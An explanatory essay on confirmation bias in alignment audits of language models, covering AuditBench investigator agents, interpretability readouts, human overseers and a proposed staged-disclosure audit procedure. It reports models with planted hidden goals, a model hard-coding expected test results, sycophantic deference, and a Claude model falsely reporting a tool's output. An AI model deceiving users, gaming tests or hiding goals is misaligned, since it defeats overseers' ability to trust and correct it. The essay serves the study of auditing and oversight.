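Computer security is a good place to look for bias because researchers know which files contain a flaw. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 250 pairs of files from real software, each pairing a file with a known vulnerability with its repaired version. Three of the vulnerable files were unusable. The researchers asked six language models whether each file was vulnerable, varying only the wording of the request. One wording was neutral, two suggested that the file had a flaw, and two suggested that it didn't. The table compares the neutral wording with the most reassuring one, which asserted that the file did not have the type of flaw in question.

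| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, reassured | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
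| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Reassuring suggestions cut detection by 16 to 93 percentage points in five of the models. The drop in Opus 4.5 was 6.9 points, small enough to be due to chance. Random errors can't explain the overall pattern, because they would not all have gone in the direction of the suggestion.

However, the models did not become worse at telling vulnerable files from repaired ones. They also flagged fewer repaired files, so the suggestion mostly moved their threshold for flagging, as the one-line labels did for people judging faces. Under the neutral wording, most models flagged nearly every file, so a flag was almost no evidence of a flaw. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files and 95.7% of the repaired ones. After the reassurance, it missed more flaws, but the gap between the two rates grew from about 2 percentage points to about 21. Being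 asked to look for vulnerabilities may itself have made the models expect to find one, and the reassurance partly offset that.

Some repaired files may have contained other, genuine flaws, so flags on them were not necessarily false alarms. Under the neutral wording, the models also reached many correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. When Alexopoulos and a colleague compared the models' explanations with the repairs, between 46% and 71% of the explanations for vulnerable files pointed to an unrelated problem, depending on the model.

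In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of an auditor reading another tool's conclusion. They showed eight models the same code with a report that an earlier analysis had found it either safe or vulnerable. Switching the earlier verdict shifted the models' own verdicts by an average of 23.5%, on a measure based on detections and false alarms. Most models followed the earlier verdict, but some moved away from it.

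Here too, detections and false alarms changed by nearly the same amount, and the share of flags that were correct stayed about the same. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" but could not identify the flaw. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the wording of the task and the supposed seniority of the programmer. Across these experiments, context generally had 1.3 to 2 times as much influence on judgments of flaws that take reasoning to find as on judgments of flaws with a recognisable pattern. Similarly, in the fingerprint results, stories changed judgments of ambiguous prints but not of clear ones. The models had only ten words for each explanation, though, which may have limited how carefully they reasoned.

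A model may have good reason to follow an earlier scanner's verdict, because the scanner may usually be right. But the model's agreement isn't an independent second opinion, and neither is that of a verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion.

### A guess the model made itself

An investigator agent also forms its own hypotheses, and these can bias its search for evidence. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and must discover the rule by proposing other sets of three and learning whether each one fits.

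Suppose the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", while the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers". Proposing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and leaves the wrong guess intact. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this one refutes the guess, which had predicted a no. Wason called a test compatible if it fits the player's current guess and incompatible if it doesn't. The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for one's own view, with the ratio

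I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

A low ratio means that the player mostly proposes examples that it expects to fit.

The study tested eight models. Three were run both with and without written reasoning before each answer, so the study's summary counts eleven "models". Each played 80 games of up to 45 rounds. All eleven proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Qwen3-32B with reasoning had the lowest ratio, about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones, and found the rule in 41% of its games.

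The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model had to pick a property of its last example and propose numbers with the opposite property. Under the second, it had to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. With the "opposites" instruction, Qwen3-32B's ratio rose to 0.54 and its success rate to 61%.

Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Their results for individual models show that these averages cover only the six models that reasoned before answering. The five that didn't averaged 19% without an instruction, 25% with the "opposites" instruction, and 13% with the other. Advice to seek counterexamples therefore seems to help models that can work out what a counterexample would be.

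Confirmation bias was also not the main reason models failed. The three models tested with and without reasoning did much better with it, even though their ratios fell. A compatible test isn't always biased, either. If the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, only an example that fits the guess can expose the error.

Both situations occur in audits. An auditor who thinks the target just likes chocolate will find more chocolate in every recipe it requests, and will never learn that the target is trying to please reward models. The true goal is broader than the guess, so the auditor has to test the target on something other than recipes. The guess can also be too broad. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who thinks it flatters everyone can find the mistake with a compatible test, by posing as an ordinary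 user and showing it bad work.

### Summaries from another tester

AuditBench shows how such habits affect a complete audit. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the same investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a different tool in each setting, and ran it 16 times on each target. The agent could write 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, before it had to name its ten candidate behaviours. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, so a false suspicion lowered the score only if it took the place of the right answer or of the work needed to find it.

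The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the target model, and in 30.9% when it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model based on prepared scenarios. The researchers ran 106 scenarios several times on each target, had another model score how concerning and bizarre the target's behaviour was, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations.

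That small overall drop includes two large changes in opposite directions. The agent found one planted behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 17 of 64 runs without the summaries and 41 of 64 with them. It found another, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs without the summaries but only 37 of 64 with them. Noise from the summaries would not by itself explain why the agent got so much better at finding one behaviour and so much worse at finding the other.

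Agents that read Petri's summaries relied on them instead of exploring, and questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Reading the summaries didn't leave them less room for questions, because text from tools didn't count towards the 25,000-token limit. In half of these runs, the agents also used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit dramatic sabotage, so its summaries suggested a kind of flaw that few of the targets had.

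Distraction and bias both seem to have contributed to the agent's poor performance. Asking fewer questions would have hurt the agent whatever the summaries were about, while its interest in self-preservation came from their content. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents equally long summaries of conversations with an unrelated model. If those agents did just as badly, distraction alone could explain the loss.

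Auditors use tools to get leads, so following one is not a fault. The harm came because the agents stopped looking for other things, as did the examiners who searched a seized disk after hearing that the suspect was innocent or guilty. The agents also misinterpreted at least one behaviour. Petri's summaries directly described a planted behaviour that makes the target peppier as a conversation goes on, but agents read it as sycophancy and missed it. Sycophancy is a much better-known flaw in chatbots, so the agents may have seen what they expected, or they may just have been careless.

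### A tool that extracts false confessions

The most harmful tool in AuditBench was honesty steering, which lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. This tool takes the difference between the target's activations at the end of an honest reply and at the end of a deceptive one, and adds it to the target's activations while the target answers. For each question, the agent received both the normal answer and the steered one.

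Steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. The agents noticed that the two answers differed, took the difference as a clue, and wasted effort on false leads. An examiner who hears a false confession is in a similar position, except that the agents had prompted these confessions and could get more with every question.

The false admissions all made the target look misaligned, so this is more than noise. But the success rate doesn't show how strongly the agents believed them. With ten guesses allowed, an agent could doubt every admission and still fail because it had spent its time checking them. Belief would matter much more in a real audit, where an auditor might report a confession as a finding.

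### When a readout points the right way

One of the hidden behaviours is scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, which the target expresses only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it also had SAE readouts.

The researchers produced the readouts by running the target on 50 general questions and recording which features were most active. Another model removed features that concerned only grammar or formatting, and dropped places in the text where the active features had no common theme. The remaining features included some related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent used these features, which were not findings in themselves, to decide what to ask about. It questioned the target on AI policy until it saw that the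 target opposed regulation of AI in particular.

Much as Petri's summaries did, the SAE influenced the agent by directing its attention to a topic. This time the topic was the right one, and the agent tested the suggestion on the target's behaviour before reporting anything. Taken alone, a difference between 1 and 8 successes in 16 is unlikely to be chance, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an illustration from many combinations of tools and targets, and SAEs made little difference overall. Activation oracles did better on the same target, with 14 successes in 16.

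The three most successful tools gave the agent no interpretations. In each, a second model wrote a large and varied batch of prompts, and the agent received them with the target's raw responses. These tools raised the overall success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Auditors may do better with evidence than with an interpretation of it, but the number of examples could also explain the result. The tools supplied far more examples than an agent would have collected alone, and without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

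Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but doesn't help the agent. Only part of this gap comes from misleading suggestions. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could have the target continue a piece of plain text, they never did. Another target cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its SAE readouts included references to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code. They might have done better if the readouts had influenced them more.

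### Three tools that changed answers but not accuracy

The planted flaws in AuditBench came from narrow training, which can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether readouts help explain behaviour that nobody planted. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

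CHIVE is a system in which an agent looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function with two parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

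The researchers knew whether each edit to a prompt made a large difference to Gemma's behaviour, so they could use the edits to test other language models' predictions. They asked these predictors 1,294 questions. For each question, the predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would make a large difference. Some predictors could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times per question. None could run the edited prompt, because that would have revealed the answer.

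The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
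| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, even with more consultations or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

The readouts did affect the predictors' answers. NLA readouts changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't. More than four-fifths of these changes were to "this edit will have no effect". As a result, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the overall score didn't show this consistent bias.

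The bias probably came from what the readouts left out. They usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but an NLA readout explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A predictor that treats this omission as evidence will keep concluding that the two are unconnected.

Two examples from earlier runs show how the same tendency can help or hurt. In one, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended one that can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to choose differently if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's readouts suggested that Gemma distinguished between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

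In the other example, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The readouts mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor attributed the choice to his fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, lowering its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. Without the readouts, the predictor had noted that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

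The NLA's readouts caused a different problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro by disturbing how it ranked the edits. Its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't have changed AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, so the drop looks more like the result of noise, or of misreadings that varied from one question to the next. The same readouts can therefore affect two auditors differently, and testing a tool with one model doesn't show that it is safe for another.

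These results may not apply to an audit for hidden goals. In CHIVE, the cause was usually a feature of the prompt, which the predictor could already read. A planted goal is easier to notice in a readout because it may introduce an idea absent from the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. CHIVE's results apply better to the common case where an auditor has a strange transcript and wants to know what caused it.

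### Would the auditor have guessed it anyway?

Some researchers accept that readouts are unreliable but value them as a source of ideas. Karvonen and colleagues tested this view on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a Claude model behaved oddly. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, which researchers traced to faulty training examples. In another, a Claude model kept giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem even though its working was right, apparently because it had memorised an incorrect solution.

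Two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, were given a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for their five best explanations. Neither model could have read about the cases in training. Over ten attempts per case, each model had the published explanation among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In the Russian case, the published explanation was Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5's in three.

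If an auditor would have thought of an explanation anyway, a readout that mentions it is not a discovery. The readout may still help confirm the explanation, but only if neither the auditor's expectation nor a similar one the tool learned in training caused the readout to mention it. The three tools, however, gave no help in choosing between plausible explanations.

A forensic scientist would notice that the people who wrote the test's descriptions knew the answers and could have included a revealing detail without meaning to. The test also covered only four cases. Even if a model readily lists an explanation when asked, the investigators may not have thought of it at the time.

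Agents also bring expectations to an audit that don't come from any tool. For example, the investigator in the 2026 auditing game mostly searched data from later training. When it had only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLA readouts were "almost a distraction" for these agents, which already had a faster route to the answer.

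The NLA improved the success rate of agents that could search all the data. It also allowed agents with no training data to find the root cause, sometimes by describing chocolate in a recipe as a known bias of reward models. Such a readout may have corrected an agent's own expectation and drawn it away from the wrong part of the data, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test whether this is why the success rate rose.

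### People who check an AI's answers

Human overseers have more at stake than an investigator agent, and can look things up outside the audit. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking things up helps people catch an AI's mistakes. According to the instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants saw a question with two possible answers and moved a slider to show which one they favoured and how sure they were. They then read the AI's answer, adjusted the slider, searched online, and adjusted it again if they had learned something.

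After their research, participants in both the control group and the group that followed a special checking procedure were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Neither group did better overall.

The shift in confidence was systematic, since random noise from the research would have made some people more confident in a wrong answer and others less, with little change on average. But the participants' own bias may not fully explain it. The instructions allowed them to look up concepts from the AI's answer, which could have led them to pages that supported it. A popular misconception could also have shaped both the AI's answer and the websites. Researchers could test how much the AI's answer contributed by having a comparison group do its research before seeing that answer.

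Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which people had seemed to supervise an AI successfully. They suggest that many participants followed a simple strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the AI's. If people know the answer to a share k of the questions, and the AI is right on a share m of the rest, this strategy gives

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

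In an invented example, people know 40% of the answers (k = 0.4) and the AI is right on 80% of the remaining questions (m = 0.8), so overall accuracy is 88%. If the questions are harder and people know only 5% of the answers, with m unchanged, accuracy falls to 81% and the humans contribute almost nothing. An experiment with easy questions can therefore make human oversight look effective when it would fail on the questions for which people need the AI. Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to the simple procedures they tested.

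An explanation can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

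With 700 predictions in each condition, a gain of two points could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, but some of that rise may reflect practice, because the explanation always came second. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer used this to predict how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

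Neither experiment used professional auditors or readouts of a model's activations. An auditor who knows how often these tools confabulate may be harder to persuade than a volunteer. But the volunteers could check GPT-4's explanation against their own knowledge of the subject, which an auditor can't do with a readout about what a model suspects.

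## How could an AI audit control the order in which information is revealed?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which investigators gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model had been told that users could not see the tool's output, for security reasons, and that it should report results accurately. It falsely told the user that the tool had returned 491.

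In an early look at the model's SAE features, the investigators found some related to bugs and deception, so they considered whether the model had meant to deceive the user. They then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. The graph suggested a more innocent explanation, in which the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a feature for numbers ending in 91, left over from that early calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool.

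The readouts sounded worse, with a verbalizer describing the activations just after the model wrote "491" in phrases such as "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer" and "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." (Anthropic called this tool an activation oracle, but nobody asked it a question, so it worked like an NLA.) When the investigators had the model write the user's next message, it wrote lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model had first repeated its earlier answer and then recognised that its report was misleading.

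Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published NLA readouts from the same case, which mentioned deception at the answer but not at the words before it. They too concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone.

### One readout, two auditors

An auditor who expects deceit can read the same material differently. "About to complete a deceptive response" sounds like an intention, and the lack of any earlier mention might mean that the tool missed it. That objection is fair, because NLA descriptions in the blackmail scenario missed suspicions that the model had written out. The attribution graph explains why the model produced 491 rather than 492, but it is less clear that it explains why the model presented 491 as the tool's result.

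An auditor with no such expectation would probably notice the timing first, because a plan to deceive should leave some trace before the answer. They might also notice that the readout is literally false, since the answer 491 was correct, not "subtly wrong", and only the claim about the tool was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a specific claim more when it recurs across neighbouring words, and this one appeared late. But an auditor who expected a harmless bug could use the same points to dismiss a real deception.

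The innocent reading seems more likely, mainly because the graph supports it, and the graph depends less on how someone interprets a sentence. However, the two published accounts present the steps in different orders. The February 2026 system card presents the graph before the readouts. In the May paper, the readouts suggest the innocent explanation and the graph then confirms it. Neither account includes a dated record of what the investigators believed after each step, so an outsider can't tell whether they reached the innocent explanation from the readouts or interpreted the readouts that way because they had already seen the graph.

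### A possible sequence

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) gives fingerprint examiners such a record by making them commit to a reading of the evidence before they see the suspect's prints. Dror applies the same principle to detectives, who should watch the camera footage before they read what eyewitnesses said. An AI audit could apply it in six steps, although no published trial appears to have tested such a sequence on any AI audit:

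1. An information manager, who knows the whole case, chooses the conversations to examine and adds some innocent ones. The manager also decides where in each conversation the tool will read the activations, and how far the analyst may revise earlier judgments.
2. The tool describes the activations without receiving a question. The analyst sees only these descriptions, and records every explanation they suggest, with a confidence level for each.
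3. The analyst receives the conversations, including the target's instructions, checks the descriptions against them and updates the record.
4. The tool answers neutral questions, such as "What is the assistant doing here?", and the analyst updates the record again.
5. The tool answers specific questions, such as "Is the assistant deceiving the user?" and "Is the assistant repeating an answer it worked out earlier?" It answers the same questions about the innocent conversations.
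6. The analyst submits a conclusion. Only then does the manager reveal the incident report, other auditors' findings and the developer's theory. If the analyst's opinion changes, the new one goes beside the old one in the report and doesn't replace it.

In the 491 case, the analyst at step 2 would read about an arithmetic problem, then a number, and finally a deceptive response. The analyst might reasonably write, "The model noticed that something in its reply was false. I see no sign of a plan before the answer. I am moderately confident." At step 3, the analyst would learn from the conversation what was false. If the analyst's suspicion rose sharply only at step 6, a reviewer would know that it came from the incident report, not the activations.

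The manager has to choose the reading points in advance because nobody can read everything and the choice can decide the result. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. An auditor who had read only the activation at "491" would have seen the mention of deception without learning that it was absent earlier. A fixed rule, such as reading every token from the tool's output to the end of the reply, would prevent this. The layer also affects what an NLA's output covers. In the 2026 auditing game, the output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it often mentioned the target's individual habits.

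Specific questions come late because they can suggest the answer. *Operation makalu air crash* gives a forensic example, a question to a dead passenger's family: "did the deceased have his upper right tooth extracted?" Questions to the target model also belong late. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that when an auditor asks a model whether a conversation was a test, the model can combine clues that it had not combined at the time. A "yes" may therefore reflect what the model worked out after hearing the question.

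A list of features to watch for amounts to a set of specific questions. Before investigating individual cases, Anthropic had chosen SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and it monitored them on part of the model's training transcripts. This is a sensible way to find conversations worth examining, but telling an analyst that the deception feature was active gives them a reason to suspect deception before they read the conversation. The manager should therefore withhold that information until step 5.

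A program can enforce the order by releasing each file only after it has saved the previous judgment in a log that the analyst can't edit. Software can also do part of the manager's job. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a system in which one language model reviews another's choice between two responses. A separate detector identifies what kind of bias might be present and selects a suitable reviewer, but the reviewer's instructions don't mention bias, because a warning would influence the review. The reviewer still reads the first model's reasoning and answer, whereas an audit that followed LSU would hide these as well as the suspected bias.

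### What should come early, and what late?

The expanded version of LSU orders information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. Nobody has measured these for the material in an AI audit. The worksheet that Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed for crime laboratories is a starting point, because many items in an audit have a rough forensic equivalent. The table gives their ratings for those equivalents on a scale from 1 to 5. A high rating is a reason to delay or withhold the information.

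| Information in an audit | Nearest forensic equivalent | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the analyst sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written without a question | Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Step 2 |
| The conversation itself | Sample from the suspect | 4 | 4 | 1 | Step 3 |
| A tool's ranking of suspicious conversations | Ranked list from a database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Step 6 |
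| Results of audits of similar models | Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 | Step 6 |
| Another auditor's finding | Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Step 6 |
| The developer's theory | Explicit suggestion of a conclusion | 4 | 4 | 5 | Step 6 |
| The target's admission of a hidden goal | Confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Step 6 |
| News that a release depends on the result | Knowledge that a case depends on the result | 5 | 1 | 5 | Never |

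The ratings in the first row are too generous to AI tools. An unprompted readout is already an interpretation, more like a colleague's description of a smudged fingerprint than the print itself. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the false summaries that one NLA first trained on still shaped its descriptions at the end of training. An unprompted readout should perhaps be rated 3 for biasing power and 4 or 5 for subjectivity. It still belongs near the start because, like a smudged fingerprint, it is easy to reinterpret.

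The second row is debatable for another reason. A conversation is much more objective than a readout, which is a reason to show it first. But an analyst who has already seen the model report 491 instead of 492 may take a vague phrase in the readout about "a discrepancy" as a sign of guilt. Otgaar and colleagues advise forensic experts to start with the actual evidence, but here both the readout and the conversation could count as that. An AI audit can try both orders by giving each one to a separate copy of the AI analyst.

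The target's admission rates a 5 for irrelevance only when the task is to interpret activations. It is important evidence in the audit as a whole, so someone other than the analyst who reads the activations should assess it. Otherwise, the admission may count twice.

### Does the order matter?

The nearest thing to a trial is *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which tested whether automated auditors work better with more context. The auditors used Petri to look for three kinds of bad behaviour in models doing programming tasks. Some also received a real open-source codebase, which earlier research had found makes such tests more realistic. Average ratings for reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, were lower with the codebase in the two pairs of auditor and target that had shown a meaningful amount of it. They fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a ten-point scale. The other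 two pairs showed almost no reward hacking with or without the codebase.

A single extra resource can therefore change an audit's result considerably. The targets may have cheated less because the tasks seemed more real or because the auditors set them fewer temptations. The experiment varied what the auditors received but not when they received it, so it can't show whether a staged release would help.

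Experiments on people give some reason to doubt that delaying irrelevant information reduces bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, defend a study in which 308 lay people judged how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime. The participants used a standard scoring tool that requires only certain facts. Some also received irrelevant details, either before or after they used the tool. These details biased their judgments equally in both cases.

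Critics replied that expanded LSU would exclude irrelevant details altogether, not postpone them. They also objected that the researchers had told participants the tool's correct score, which doesn't happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that forensic psychologists often have no clear rule about what is relevant, so they use irrelevant information anyway. Alignment auditors have much the same problem, since almost anything about a model might matter.

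In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants likewise abandoned conclusions they had drawn from an autopsy once they learned the circumstances of the death. An analyst who reads the incident report at step 6 will probably shift their judgment towards it too. The sequence can't prevent that, but it preserves the earlier judgment, and only that judgment should count as evidence from the activations. The revised opinion is useful as an opinion about the whole case. Information the analyst never needs, such as the release date, should stay hidden even at step 6.

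### Hiding names

An analyst can have expectations about a name without reading any report about it. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) measured this effect in a system that uses language models to look for drug targets. For each of four cancers, Claude received figures on 100 genes, such as how often each one mutates, and had to pick and rank the 20 best targets using only those figures. Claude saw the genes' real names in one session and codes such as "Gene_088" in a separate session.

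On average, about three of the top 20 genes (16%) differed between the two sessions. In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked KRAS, one of the best-known cancer genes, first when it saw the name and fifth when it saw the code. With the name visible, it justified the ranking by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data. The lists differed most, by 25%, for a brain cancer whose data gave the weakest signal. Context likewise influences fingerprint judgments most when the prints are ambiguous.

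Comparing the blinded and unblinded rankings shows how much of an answer came from the gene names and how much from the figures. Cuccarese explicitly does not claim that the blinded rankings are better. Both kinds of list recovered the same number of genes that approved drugs already target, and knowing that drugs can act on KRAS is useful to someone developing a drug. To interpret the comparison, a laboratory should also run the same prompt twice, because a language model's rankings vary a little between identical runs, and some of the 16% may be this variation.

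Codes don't always hide an identity. KRAS is mutated in about 42% of colorectal cancers, so anyone who knows the field can recognise it from that figure alone, even if it is labelled Gene_088. A company's size and industry can also identify it in a list of coded shares. Cuccarese recommends that analysts look for such clues and rescale them, group them into broad ranges or remove them, but each step also removes information that the analysis might need.

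An audit could hide the names of the target, its developer and the test. This would help most when analysts compare several models and expect one of them to be worse. Analysts would often work out what was hidden, though. Models have recognisable writing styles, and in the 491 case the tool gets simple arithmetic wrong, so an analyst will guess that it is probably rigged and that the test concerns honesty. An auditor can still run the analysis with and without the names and report the difference, which would at least show readers how much the names mattered.

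### Analysts without a memory

An AI analyst can start again from the same state with no memory of the case, whereas a fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession can't be made to forget it. This makes several of the procedures above much easier to carry out than in a crime laboratory. One copy can read the activations with the incident report, another can read them without it, and fifty more can repeat each condition to show how much the answers vary by chance.

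An audit can also reset the target's context between questions. Talaei and colleagues told one of their auditing agents to ask the target a question of fewer than ten words, such as "Name something you like", and then erase the conversation before asking the next. After 15 to 20 answers, the agent looked for anything that came up more often than chance would explain. They told the agent that earlier conversation can hide a subtle preference. A reset also stops the auditor's previous questions from leading the target.

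Restarts would also let researchers test whether an AI analyst performs better when it receives information in stages, an experiment that forensic science still lacks. Researchers could mix model organisms with known flaws and clean models, randomly assign copies of the same analyst to receive the information in stages or all at once, and count correct findings and false alarms. Recruiting human experts for such an experiment would take years. For the AI version, AuditBench already supplies 56 flawed models.

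However, a restart doesn't remove what all the copies learned in training, which may include the answer. Anthropic has published the 491 case twice, and a model that learned about it in training could not analyze it blind.

### When a list of answers works better

The strongest objection to delaying specific questions is that they can get better answers than open ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with target models that had each learned to keep one of 20 words secret. An activation oracle had to name the word from the target's activations. It either answered freely, or the researchers calculated the probability it gave each of the 20 words and took the highest. The table shows how often each method was right across 6,000 attempts per oracle. Random guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time.

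| Target model | Free answer | Choice from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

When the oracles answered freely and got it wrong, they usually named none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. On those same attempts, they identified the right word from the list between a third and half of the time. Even when an oracle had failed to name the word in twenty free answers, it identified the word from the list about one time in four. An audit that allowed only open questions would therefore miss information that the tool could have reported.

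This is a good argument for asking specific questions, but not for asking them first. Nor does it support leading questions such as "Is the secret word blue?", which favour one answer, because a list of 20 words suggests all of them equally. The auditor in this experiment also had a great advantage, because the right word was always on the list. Torrielli and colleagues say that auditing is hardest and most important when nobody knows the possible answers in advance, as with a hidden objective. The auditor then has to build the list, and could do so from the free descriptions and neutral questions in steps 2 to 4.

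The researchers also asked the oracles to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was more confident on average when it was wrong. For free-form answers, a better measure was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts. An analyst could record that figure at each step, although it doesn't protect against leading questions.

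### Adding foils

A list also has a weakness, because the oracle has to choose an answer even if the right one is missing or the target has no secret. Suppose an auditor offers deception and a software fault as explanations for the false report in the 491 case. An oracle with no information about the cause will still pick deception about half the time, or more often if the word fits the conversation better.

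Foils can expose this. They are answers that the auditor knows to be wrong but that sound plausible enough to attract a guess. In the 491 case, the real candidates might be that the model wanted to hide a fault from the user, that it repeated its earlier answer, or that it misunderstood the instruction about security. The manager could add motives that nothing in the case supports, such as hiding a copyright violation. If the oracle picks one of these, the analyst knows that it has made a mistake. The value of a choice depends on two rates:

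value of a choice = p(oracle picks it | it is true) / p(oracle picks it | it is false)

In an invented example, an oracle choosing from a list of 20 items picks deception for 60% of deceptive targets. If it spreads its choices evenly when the target is honest, it picks deception 5% of the time, and the value is 60/5, or 12. But if deception is the only item that fits the conversation, the oracle might pick it for 40% of honest targets, and the value falls to 60/40, or 1.5. Adding 19 absurd foils therefore achieves almost nothing. The auditor can check how often the oracle picks deception for honest targets by running the same list on models known to be honest.

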